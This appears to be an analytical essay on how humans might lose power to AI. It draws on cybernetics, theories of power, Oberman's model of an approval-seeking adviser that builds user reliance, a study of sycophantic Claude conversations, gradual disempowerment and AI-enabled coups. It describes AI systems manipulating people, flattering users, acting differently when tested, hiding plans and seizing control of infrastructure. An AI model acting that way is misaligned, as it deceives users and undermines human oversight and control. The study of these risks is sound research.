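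Finally, the parts of an organisation must pursue goals that fit the goals of the whole. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. The chatbot's goal was presumably to be helpful, which airlines normally want from customer service. The same failure could do much more harm in an AI system that approved medicines or managed a country's grain reserves.

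Many organisations can also lose control at the same moment. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2025 three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. When thousands of firms make decisions separately, their mistakes tend to differ and happen at different times. If the firms all use the same model, one fault could disrupt them all at once, and again no AI system would gain anything.

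### How many responses are enough?

The phrase "requisite variety" comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist Ashby (1956) made the idea precise with a simple game. A disturbance determines the row of a table, a regulator then picks a column in response, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome.

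Ashby assumed that one response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. To bring several disturbances to the same outcome, the regulator must therefore answer each of them with a different response. If it has 50 responses, it can bring at most 50 disturbances to any one outcome. This gives his law of requisite variety:

minimum number of outcomes = number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

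(rounded up if the result is not a whole number). Ashby summed it up by writing that "variety can destroy variety".

Suppose a food safety agency faces 1,000 kinds of problem and has 50 ways of responding. However cleverly it chooses, it must allow at least

1,000 ÷ 50 = 20

different outcomes. Now suppose that AI helps companies invent new ingredients and processes, so the agency faces 10,000 kinds of problem, while cuts leave it with only 25 responses. The minimum becomes

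10,000 ÷ 25 = 400

The number of problems has risen tenfold and the number of responses has halved, so the minimum is twenty times as high.

A large number of outcomes matters because only some of them are acceptable. Suppose the public would be satisfied with any of 10 outcomes. Each response can produce each of these for only one problem, so at first the agency can deal satisfactorily with at most 10 × 50 = 500 problems, or half of the total. Later it can deal with at most 10 × 25 = 250, or 2.5% of the new total, even though it still has all its legal powers.

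The agency could also lose control just by losing understanding. To choose the right response, a regulator must know which disturbance it faces, and Ashby accordingly held that its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to receive information. Suppose the agency still has its original 1,000 problems and 50 responses, but the science has become so complicated that its staff can sort the problems into only 10 kinds. They will then give the same response to every problem of one kind, so they will use no more than 10 of their responses. The minimum number of outcomes rises from 20 to

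1,000 ÷ 10 = 100

and the 40 unused responses make no difference. Much the same happened to the man with the safe, who could still turn the dial in every possible way.

Ashby also applied the law to dictators. It implied that Hitler's own power to regulate Germany was that of one man, although people commonly said he had total control over the country. Ashby admitted that the claim still needed testing and thought its main virtue was that it was exact. If it is right, a dictator of the world would find civilisation hard to steer by himself, and AI systems that followed his orders would remove one of the main limits on his power.

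### When a few responses go a long way

The assumption behind these figures is often false. Taking a product off the shelves protects people from almost any contaminant in it, so one response gives the same good outcome for many problems. Ashby allowed for this. If each response gives each of its outcomes for k different disturbances, the minimum falls to

disturbances ÷ (responses × k)

If k is 40, the agency with 10,000 problems and 25 responses needs to allow only 10,000 ÷ (25 × 40) = 10 outcomes. It had to allow 20 before AI made its work harder, when every response had to fit a single problem.

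Heylighen and Joslyn similarly argue in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* that a controller does not always need at least as many responses as there are disturbances, though people often cite the law as proof that it does. Their example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and avoids many different poisons. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026), which applies the law to urban water systems, also notes that some variety matters much less than the rest. A city's water managers need to be ready for a drought, but they can ignore most changes in the colour of the river.

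We can't use the law to predict how much control people will lose to AI, because nobody has counted the disturbances AI will cause or the responses available to people. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a single audit cannot be the only check on AI agents that keep finding new ways to do their tasks, because their behaviour will keep changing after the audit. The paper calls this an application of the law, not a proof.

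The law still helps identify when people are in danger of losing control. This happens when AI produces new kinds of problem faster than people find ways to deal with them, especially if each problem needs its own solution. Broad remedies are valuable for the same reason. A court that had to examine every suspicious recording might never catch up, but a rule admitting only recordings from devices with a secure digital signature would deal with thousands of forgeries at once.

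### Haven't people always relied on things they don't understand?

Most people who use a bank or a telephone could not explain how it works, and they are not obviously disempowered. Chin and colleagues give the example of a truck driver who did not design his brakes and could not build them, but can use them, check them and report a fault, which is usually enough. They also point out that matches have made people better at lighting fires, even though few can still light one by rubbing sticks together.

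Control requires being able to predict what something will do, and people can often do that without knowing why it does it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. They knew from experience what it did, and for most purposes that was enough. Engineers understand how brakes work, while nobody fully understands a large AI model, but that difference doesn't by itself show that people can't control the model.

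However, experience is a good guide only if a thing keeps behaving the same way. Aspirin is the same drug every year, and it works the same way at home as in a clinical trial. But companies replace their AI models every few months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and can behave differently when they do. The report adds that pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world. So people have less reason to rely on an AI system's record than on aspirin's.

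How much this matters depends on what people use the system for. Viewers may waste an evening if nobody can predict which films an AI system will recommend, but a country could lose control of its heating and hospitals if nobody can predict how the system running its electricity grid will respond to a storm. The objection is right that ignorance is often harmless, but this is mostly when people can notice a failure in time and have something else to fall back on. The truck driver's ignorance about his brakes would be more dangerous if he could not test them and every truck in the country had the same fault.

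The world might also change too fast for experience to help. For example, if AI systems transformed culture faster than people could follow, rules of thumb that take ten years to learn could be out of date in two. People took generations to adapt to the printing press.

### Could AI help people understand and steer?

AI can also make the world easier to understand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI can make complex topics in medicine and public health more accessible and help people discuss divisive subjects constructively. A patient who couldn't follow the research on her disease can now ask an AI system to explain it, then ask her doctor better questions.

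It can add responses as well. Chin and colleagues mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins and has made possible research that scientists could not do before. They also describe a navigation system that detects a closed road and immediately suggests another route. If AI gave the food safety agency 1,000 responses to its 10,000 problems, the minimum number of outcomes would be

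10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10

which is half of what it was before AI made the agency's work harder. By the law of requisite variety, people keep control as long as their responses grow at least as fast as the disturbances.

Forgery shows why they might not. Suppose a forged recording costs $100 to make and $1,000 to check, and that forgers spend $10,000 a year. They make 100 forgeries, and checking them all costs the courts $100,000. In general,

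cost of checking every forgery = forgers' spending × (cost of one check ÷ cost of one forgery)

If AI makes both forging and checking recordings ten times cheaper, the forgers make ten times as many and the courts still pay $100,000 to check them. If forging becomes a hundred times cheaper and checking only ten times cheaper, the courts pay $1 million. Cheaper checking isn't enough if the price of forging falls further. The courts would do better with a rule that made most forgeries useless, as the signature rule would.

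There is no general reason to expect AI to help people who cause problems more than people who solve them. Chin and colleagues cite Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it, but this is a rule of thumb about arguments. In other fields, defenders may have the advantage. For example, an AI system that finds every weakness in a program before release could save users from thousands of attacks.

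Help from AI has limits even when it works. Explanations can contain errors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems often give answers that match what users already think. People who have no other way to check an explanation may get into the habit of deferring to it. Explanations also help only with problems that come from a lack of understanding. An AI lawyer could clearly explain the eviction notice to the tenant, but she would also need a right to appeal and a court with time to hear her.

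It also matters who uses the added responses. Suppose the food safety agency lets an AI system choose among its 1,000 responses, and food becomes safer than ever. The agency is still in control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, if its staff can tell whether food is safe and can change the system's goal. If they can do neither, the public gets what it wants only as long as the system happens to provide it.

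### How lost understanding relates to takeover

A loss of understanding can lead to AI takeover. If the staff of an electricity company no longer know what their AI systems normally do, they may not notice when the systems start to seize control of the grid. They may also be unable to run the grid by hand, so switching the systems off would be dangerous even if they noticed in time.

People could also stop understanding the world as a result of takeover. AI systems that had seized power would have little reason to explain their plans and might have good reason to hide them. As they developed new technologies and reorganised industries for their own purposes, people would find the world harder and harder to understand. But takeover doesn't require this loss of understanding, since people might understand exactly what the systems had done and why, yet be unable to undo any of it.

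People can also lose understanding and control without a takeover, as they would if forged evidence overwhelmed the courts. Losing control of an AI system is a takeover only if the system also seizes power and disempowers humanity. A system that searches for prime numbers on idle computers, for example, might stay out of human control forever without seizing power or disempowering humanity.

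## Can people lose power by relying on AI advice?

Someone who asks an AI system what to do many times a day may end up doing whatever it recommends. She still seems to keep her power, because the system only gives advice and she can always ignore it. Whether she has lost power depends partly on whether power over people includes the ability to shape what they believe and want.

### Three dimensions of power

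Dahl's policeman has power over drivers because they turn when they would otherwise have gone straight. This kind of power is easiest to see in open conflict, where one side gets its way. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping options from being considered. Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the powerful can shape what others want, so that nobody complains. In a new preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes describes these as three dimensions of power over others.

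Suppose smoke from a factory harms a town. The owner might campaign against a clean-air law and win the vote, or persuade the council never to hold one. The owner might also pay for the town's schools and festivals until residents saw the smoke as a sign of prosperity. A visitor would then see no conflict and might think the residents had freely chosen the smoke.

An AI adviser could do the same to one person. If a woman hopes to become a musician, the adviser could argue her into studying law, or list ten careers and leave out music. Over years of conversation, it could also lead her to lose interest in music, and she would never feel that anything had stopped her.

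It is hard to tell when someone has lost power in this last way, because good teachers also change what their students want, and most students are glad of it. To say that the woman lost power, we would need some idea of what she would have wanted without the adviser, or of whether she would object if she knew how it had changed her. Lukes accepts that looking for power nobody can directly observe sometimes leads to unsupported accusations and even conspiracy theories.

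Like the republicans who think only agents can dominate, he does not attribute social power to machines or algorithms. On this view, if a chatbot changed what its users wanted, only the company behind it could have power over them.

Bales does not count the shaping of beliefs and preferences as disenfranchisement, apparently because people whose beliefs an AI system has shaped still vote, govern and run companies, and so still have a say over civilisation.

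But the result could be much the same. In the earlier example of a weapons ban, people could make the ban more likely by pushing for it. If an AI system decided whether they wanted the ban, they would have as much influence as before, but the system would control how they used it. Bales therefore thinks much of what he says about disenfranchisement also applies to these cases. For example, a system with narrowly scoped goals would have little reason to shape the beliefs of a whole population.

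### How following advice becomes a habit

Some AI safety researchers have proposed making a powerful AI system safe by allowing it only to answer questions. Such a system is called an oracle. Critics have long worried that an oracle can still affect the world through the people who act on its answers. Oberman (2026) presents a mathematical model of this worry in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*.

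Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows every one and could not work out the route herself. Her goals have not changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

In the model, ε (epsilon) is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, she does what the adviser recommends with probability ε and what she would have done anyway with probability 1 − ε. Her reliance then changes as follows:

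next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, for example by flattering her, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. Her reliance, ε (epsilon), grows more slowly as it rises, because less of her behaviour is still independent.

Suppose she starts with no reliance, η is 0.1, and reliance never fades. After one round ε is 0.1, and after two it is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. Each round leaves 90% of her remaining independence, so after ten rounds

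ε = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

and she follows the advice about two-thirds of the time. If this continued, ε would approach 1. If reliance also faded at a rate of 0.05, ε would level off at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.05), or about 0.67.

### Power as what a person can guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For each plan she could follow, we find the messages that would lead to the worst result for her. Her power is the value of the plan whose worst result is best:

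W = max over her plans of (min over the adviser's messages of the value to her)

In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses each day between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without an adviser, she would always do the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, she does the hard task only when she ignores the advice, so she can guarantee an average of 1 − ε a day. After the ten rounds described above, her guaranteed average is about 0.35.

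Oberman proves that this guarantee never rises as ε rises, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done without advice. This condition is realistic for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text.

Oberman deliberately judges an adviser by the worst it could say, following Pettit's view that power can dominate people even when nobody uses it. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, the person would do it every day and lose nothing in practice. But her guarantee would still be 1 − ε, because she could not fully resist if the advice changed.

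Oberman's disempowerment index measures how much worse off she is than when she started:

index = what she could first achieve alone − what she can now expect with the adviser

Both values depend on what she wanted at the start. Suppose she could originally have achieved a life worth 10. The adviser talked her out of a degree, so the best she could now achieve alone is 7. Because she relies on its advice, she can guarantee only 4. In practice the adviser is fairly helpful, and she can expect 6. The index is 10 − 6 = 4, which Oberman divides into three parts:

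(10 − 7) + (7 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 + 3 − 2 = 4

These are the loss from where the advice has already led her, the loss of her guarantee, and a reduction for the help she actually gets. If the adviser helped her enough that she could expect 10, the index would be 0, even though she could still guarantee only 4. The index therefore measures how well her life is going more than how much control she has over it.

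### Why a sixteenth round can change the best advice

The adviser in Oberman's model is rewarded only for the user's approval, not for gaining power. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. In each round, the adviser can answer as helpfully as possible or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance.

In one numerical example, a message that builds reliance costs 0.1 of approval immediately. If the user starts with no reliance, it raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The adviser values approval 5% less for each round it has to wait. In a session of n rounds, an opening message that builds reliance therefore brings in

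0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

This comes to about 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. Only the 16-round figure exceeds the loss of 0.1, so the best policy is to answer helpfully throughout a 15-round session but to build reliance first in a 16-round one.

The numbers are invented, so sixteen has no special significance. The same adviser, with the same reward, behaves differently only because the relationship is longer. If the relationship never ended, the best policy would be to build reliance for 64 rounds, until ε reached about 0.47, and then answer helpfully. An adviser that valued approval only 1% less for each round of waiting would keep building reliance until ε was about 0.9.

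A safety test at launch would not prevent this. Oberman considers a test that a message passes if it changes no more of the user's behaviour than the share that currently follows the advice. Every message passes, because no message can change more than that share, but the share keeps growing.

Frequent resets work better, since an adviser has no reason to build reliance that will disappear before the adviser benefits from it. In the model, a reset returns ε to a low level, but wiping a chatbot's memory might not do this for a real user, who would still remember how useful the chatbot had been.

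Another safeguard is a fixed limit on ε, which protects most of the person's guarantee but may not prevent mistakes she can't undo. If ε stays at a limit of 0.1 and the adviser recommends in every round that she sell her house to a swindler, the chance that she has sold it within ten rounds is again 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### What the model leaves out

A person in Oberman's model either obeys the advice or does what she would have done without it. She can't use the advice to make a better plan of her own. A real driver whose assistant recommends an unusual turn might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. Oberman accepts that the model can overstate the losses of people who use advice in this way. The model also leaves out users who notice that the advice has become terrible and stop asking for it.

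The model also leaves out changes in what people want. Oberman links Dahl's kind of power to ε, and control of the agenda to the shrinking guarantee, but leaves the shaping of wants for future work. If an adviser made the would-be musician lose interest in music, the model could not represent the change.

The model also treats reliance as a single number, although someone might trust a chatbot about recipes and not about money. It leaves out any loss of skill through disuse. Reliance in the model grows only through messages that cultivate it, whereas real people often rely on advice because it has been good. The model is best read as showing that rewarding an adviser for approval could be enough to make it build reliance. How strong this effect is in real AI systems has to be measured.

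### Other ways to measure power

Oberman measures what one person can guarantee, given what she wants. Alex Turner's measure, POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), is roughly the value an agent could achieve by acting optimally, averaged over many goals it might have. The result depends on which goals one chooses, a dependence Oberman avoids by using the person's own. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, also consider many possible goals, but they allow for people's limited knowledge, imperfect reasoning and expectations about others. They propose that AI systems increase their measure, while Oberman studies how an adviser with a different aim might reduce human power.

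Heitzig and Potham's measure is roughly the number of goals a person can reliably reach, on a logarithmic scale:

W = log₂(v₁² + v₂² + …)

where each v is the probability that she reaches one of the goals if she tries. (The exponent can be any number above 1.) Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a power of log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0, because she cannot count on any of them.

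In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the AI researcher David Krueger gives an example of why knowledge matters. If an AI system handed you a remote control for the universe but didn't tell you what the buttons did, you would not be very powerful. Your POWER would still be enormous, because that measure assumes you would press the right buttons. Heitzig and Potham's measure would be much lower until someone labelled the buttons.

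### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Sharma and colleagues study what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant about a plan to clear a forest. The assistant could wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about nature than she really does, or draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she then submits.

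Situational disempowerment is narrower than the other kinds of disempowerment. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as situationally empowered, even though he can do very little.

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, though this is a fairly lenient test with only four levels. The researchers also looked for signs that people had actually been disempowered, such as expressions of regret.

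| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind, according to Anthropic's own summary of the research. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

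The assistant most often put users' beliefs at risk by agreeing with what they already thought. It seldom invented falsehoods. It gave some users who believed they were being persecuted replies such as "CONFIRMED". Other users asked it to write complete messages to partners or relatives, sent them, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

### Do people approve of advice that disempowers them?

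Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People may not complain because they don't know anything is wrong, as in Lukes's third dimension of power.

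This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance increases approval but does not establish it, because nobody compared how more and less reliant users rated the same answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers the model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Training on approval might therefore neither remove the problem nor make it much worse.

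Disempowerment potential also seems to have become more common. In a sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before June, but the rise continued over several months. The increase came partly from more conversations about high-risk subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

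Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. If better models led to fewer complaints about simple errors, for example, troubling conversations would make up a larger share of the sample even if they were no more common overall.

The study covers only one assistant and looks at each conversation on its own. If someone came to regret following the advice a month later, that would usually not appear in the figures, so the figures for actual disempowerment may be too low. However, the study did not compare these users with people who got advice elsewhere. A friend might also have agreed that a partner was "toxic", or written an equally regrettable message. Nor did the study weigh these cases against those in which the assistant left people better informed and more able to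 act on their values, so it does not show whether AI advice makes people more or less powerful overall.

### Heavy use is not the same as disempowerment

Measuring how much people use AI would be easier, but Krueger objects that this would not distinguish uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might simply be getting more done.

Sharma and colleagues similarly say that losing a skill or deferring to someone does not necessarily disempower people. Their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Oberman's driver, who could not find her way without the assistant, seems to be in much the same position, but in his model she has lost power. Sharma and colleagues consider whether people's beliefs and actions go wrong, while Oberman considers what people could still secure if the advice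 went wrong. Oberman's approach seems better for judging how vulnerable someone is, but it would be odd to call a driver disempowered if she always arrives where she wants to go and could easily buy a map.

Krueger suggests looking for other signs, such as whether people can predict what an AI system will do and whether they say they feel disempowered. One could also test whether they approve its decisions without checking them. Suppose an official reviews an AI system's decisions about welfare claims, and a tester secretly adds 20 that are obviously wrong. If the official approves 18 of them, she has little control over the outcome, even though every decision needs her signature. One reader replied that such tests could miss failures caused by institutions, such as when an official notices a mistake but fears the legal consequences of reporting it.

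### How reliance on advice relates to takeover

Influence over people's beliefs could help an AI system take over. A system that sought power might persuade officials to give it control of an electricity grid, or convince the public that shutting it down would be dangerous. Bales mentions social manipulation as a way for AI systems to gain power over people without force. Such manipulation would be easier if millions of people already followed an assistant's advice out of habit. A later model in the same app could inherit their trust and use it for other goals, even if the assistant that built up their reliance had not planned a takeover.

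Manipulation could also result from takeover. AI systems that had seized power might shape what people wanted so that nobody resisted, though systems that people could not threaten would have little reason to do this.

People can also lose power through advice without any takeover. Oberman's adviser seeks only approval, and in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the AI did not try to gain power. The users asked the assistant what to do, usually accepted the answer, and voluntarily gave up some of their own judgement. Anthropic says that they were not "passively manipulated".

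## Can humanity lose power when no AI tries to take it?

A whole society could give up power to AI systems that don't seek it, much as a person does by getting used to following an AI system's advice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four other researchers argue that people could lose their influence over civilisation simply because AI had become better than them at most of the work that institutions need. People could also lose power to one another, if a small group used obedient AI systems to seize control of a country. Neither would be an AI takeover, though either could leave most people just as powerless.

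### Why institutions have served people

Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A car factory owner whose workers are too ill to work has no cars to sell, and a king who starves his peasants soon has no grain and no soldiers. Being needed gives people influence even if they never vote or protest. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

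Humanity could lose power one job at a time as AI replaces people. Once an AI system does some task better or more cheaply than a person, a company that keeps its human staff will lose customers to one that uses the AI. Armies, ministries and film studios face similar competition. This can happen even if nobody involved wants people to lose power, because managers need only want their companies to survive.

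People's deliberate influence would then weaken too, because it partly depends on their being needed. A boycott hurts a company only if the boycotters have money to spend, and many would have less without wages. A president who loses an election usually leaves office, partly because soldiers and civil servants would refuse to obey him if he stayed, but AI systems in their place might not refuse.

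Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI might supply those things more effectively. For example, a website funded by advertising has a reason to keep visitors scrolling as long as possible, and an AI system might be much better at this than a human designer.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

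Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of which comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. A long general strike could cost the government up to 80% of its revenue and leave it struggling to pay its police. So it has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and to listen when they are angry.

Twenty years later, AI systems do most of the work. The government raises $300 billion, of which $285 billion comes from AI companies and $15 billion from everyone else. A general strike would cost it at most 5% of its revenue. But a company that pays a third of the AI taxes could cost the government $95 billion, or nearly 32% of its revenue, by moving abroad. Citizens can still vote, and they may receive generous benefits because the country is rich. But if the company wants to build a data centre where a town now stands, the government has a strong financial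 reason to side with the company.

Other policies would change for similar reasons. Schools partly pay for themselves today because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, but they would become only an expense if AI replaced those workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states far more influence over what citizens think and do, which would make it harder for citizens to organise against these changes.

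The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees with the paper but doubts that taxes matter so much. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, he alludes to Mitt Romney's 2012 complaint about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's influence depends on what they could do to a government that ignored them, such as rebelling, striking or not turning up for work.

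This seems a better explanation, but the example is just as worrying. Retired people pay no tax on wages and have no jobs to strike from, yet politicians compete for their votes. However, they live among workers and soldiers, who are often their children and expect to retire one day themselves. If the state needed nobody's work, retired people would have no such allies.

### How losses spread

Citizens might try to protect their position by law, for example by requiring companies to employ people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to resist. As companies make more money by replacing people, they can spend more on changing laws and public opinion, and the new laws help them replace more people.

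A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that every year, AI removes 5% of whatever economic influence people still have, and 5% of their remaining political influence. If the two losses were independent, then after twenty years people would have

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of each kind left. Now suppose that for every ten percentage points of influence people have lost in one area, the yearly loss in the other rises by one percentage point. Since both fall together,

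next year's influence = this year's influence × (0.95 − 0.1 × influence already lost)

and after twenty years only about 13% is left. The numbers are invented, but they show why protecting one area on its own might not work. A government that people still controlled could slow the economic loss, but its own independence would be shrinking as companies grew richer.

### Which kinds of power would people lose?

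At first, people might suffer only what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which they have a smaller share of a richer economy. In Bales's terms, this is partial disenfranchisement. The citizens in the example may live better than their parents did but have less say over what their country builds and where.

They might also come under domination. If people live on benefits that human officials can cut at will, and can no longer punish the officials for doing so, the officials have illegitimate power over them, however generous the benefits are. If AI systems ran the benefits office and no human could overrule them, the systems would hold this power instead, even if they had never sought it.

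Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer get necessities, is incapacitation. By then people would probably have lost nearly all their influence, since they would otherwise have used it to get food. But relative disempowerment need not lead to absolute disempowerment. A country could guarantee everyone a good income for centuries after it stopped needing their work, if something kept the guarantee in force.

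### Would people still own the machines?

People who lose their wages may still have other income. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response on the Alignment Forum, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. The podcast host Rob Wiblin put a similar objection to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors.

The response adds that even if AI systems earned wages, they might be very low. Suppose an AI accountant costs $1 an hour to run. If it charges $5, someone can run another copy and charge $4, and so on until the price is close to $1. Most of the income would then go to the people who own the computers, land and factories. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

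If people kept their money, they might also keep their influence over culture. Even if AI systems made most films, people would decide which ones to pay for. According to the response, AI could exploit people's weaknesses, as social media already does, but others would probably notice who is doing badly and copy those who are doing well.

In a discussion under *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, another contributor to the paper used an analogy to describe how owners could still lose out. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans represent the monkeys honestly, and some monkeys own index funds. But other humans, who don't care about monkeys, spend all their time getting richer and keep bidding for the land or taxing it. The monkeys eventually have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent.

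The monkey analogy works only if AI systems can own property. Humans who don't care about monkeys have their own money, but if every AI system belongs to a person, no AI system can bid against people for land. According to the critical response, there is no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own property, since a person can let AI run her company without supervision and still collect the profits. This is a good point, although an owner who never checks what her company does might not notice if it stopped serving her interests.

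The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems would let those systems accumulate wealth that belongs to no human. This would make gradual disempowerment more likely, even if it made war less likely.

Ownership also protects some people much better than others. A family with no savings would get nothing from the profits of AI unless a government chose to share them. The critical response includes both this point and a prediction that AI will concentrate economic power in a few human hands. Its argument is strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it doesn't show that most people would keep theirs.

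### Would honest AI advisers stop it?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if developers learn to make AI systems that reliably serve their users, presidents and company heads could hardly lose power by accident, because truthful AI advisers would warn them. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them negotiate. The piece guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

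Duvenaud says in his interview with Wiblin that ordinary competition can cause a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned. If two hostile countries have honest advisers, each adviser will report that an army with human officers will lose to an army without them. It may add that a government would find its own fully automated army hard to control, but this doesn't make the other country's army less dangerous. Only an agreement that both sides could verify would help.

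Better advisers might make such agreements easier to reach. But the contributor who compared people to monkeys suggested that AI diplomats might find cleverer ways to commit themselves to threats. A weaker country might also refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing out later. The contributor was unsure whether better advisers would help overall, and thought it depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together.

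These replies show how leaders could get stuck, but not how they would lose all their power. The objection in the critical response, that nobody has explained this concretely, still seems fair. The argument is more convincing when applied to ordinary people. An honest AI adviser could tell an unemployed worker exactly how she was losing influence, but could not give her anything to bargain with.

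According to the response, gradual disempowerment is more plausible if AI systems are somewhat misaligned: they don't seek power, but they flatter people and play down bad news. In its scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products. Customers prefer AI systems that give them an advantage today and say little about the distant future. People who insist on honest AI start fewer companies, so their influence shrinks. Each customer may gain relative to other people while humanity as a whole loses control of more and more resources.

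AI probably would not stay somewhat misaligned for long. Companies would have millions of AI systems working on alignment during that time. If the systems were honest enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI systems seeking power. The response also mentions a third possibility, that people might know how to make AI honest and choose not to.

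The response also suggests leaving the problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and use AI to respond. Researchers who spoke to CBS News for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October 2026 said people should prepare now, and one called it "a civilization-scale problem". Mowshowitz warns that "gradual" could still mean only a few years. Even if the process takes decades, people have a reason to act early. In the tax example, citizens could demand strong legal protections while the government still got 80% of its revenue from them. If they waited until the danger was obvious, they would have much less bargaining power.

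### Hasn't power always been concentrated?

Most people have never had much influence over their government, and companies ignored laws and bought political favours long before AI, so it may seem that AI would only continue an old trend.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that, even without AI, states have seized property, taken away rights and committed genocide. But those states still relied on people, which left people some influence, and states that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work that states need people for, a state could neglect its people without collapsing.

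The old limit was weak, and it came too late for the victims of many regimes. Still, it meant that a ruler always had to share some power with the people who carried out his orders. It has also made power hard to seize.

### Seizing power without other people's help

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers.

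At present, someone planning a coup has to persuade soldiers to take part. In established democracies this rarely works, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Suppose a general needs ten commanders to join him, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose the ten units consist of robots that run the same AI system. All ten would make the same decision, so if the system has a 50% chance of obeying the order, the coup has a 50% chance of getting all ten units. The general may not need a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

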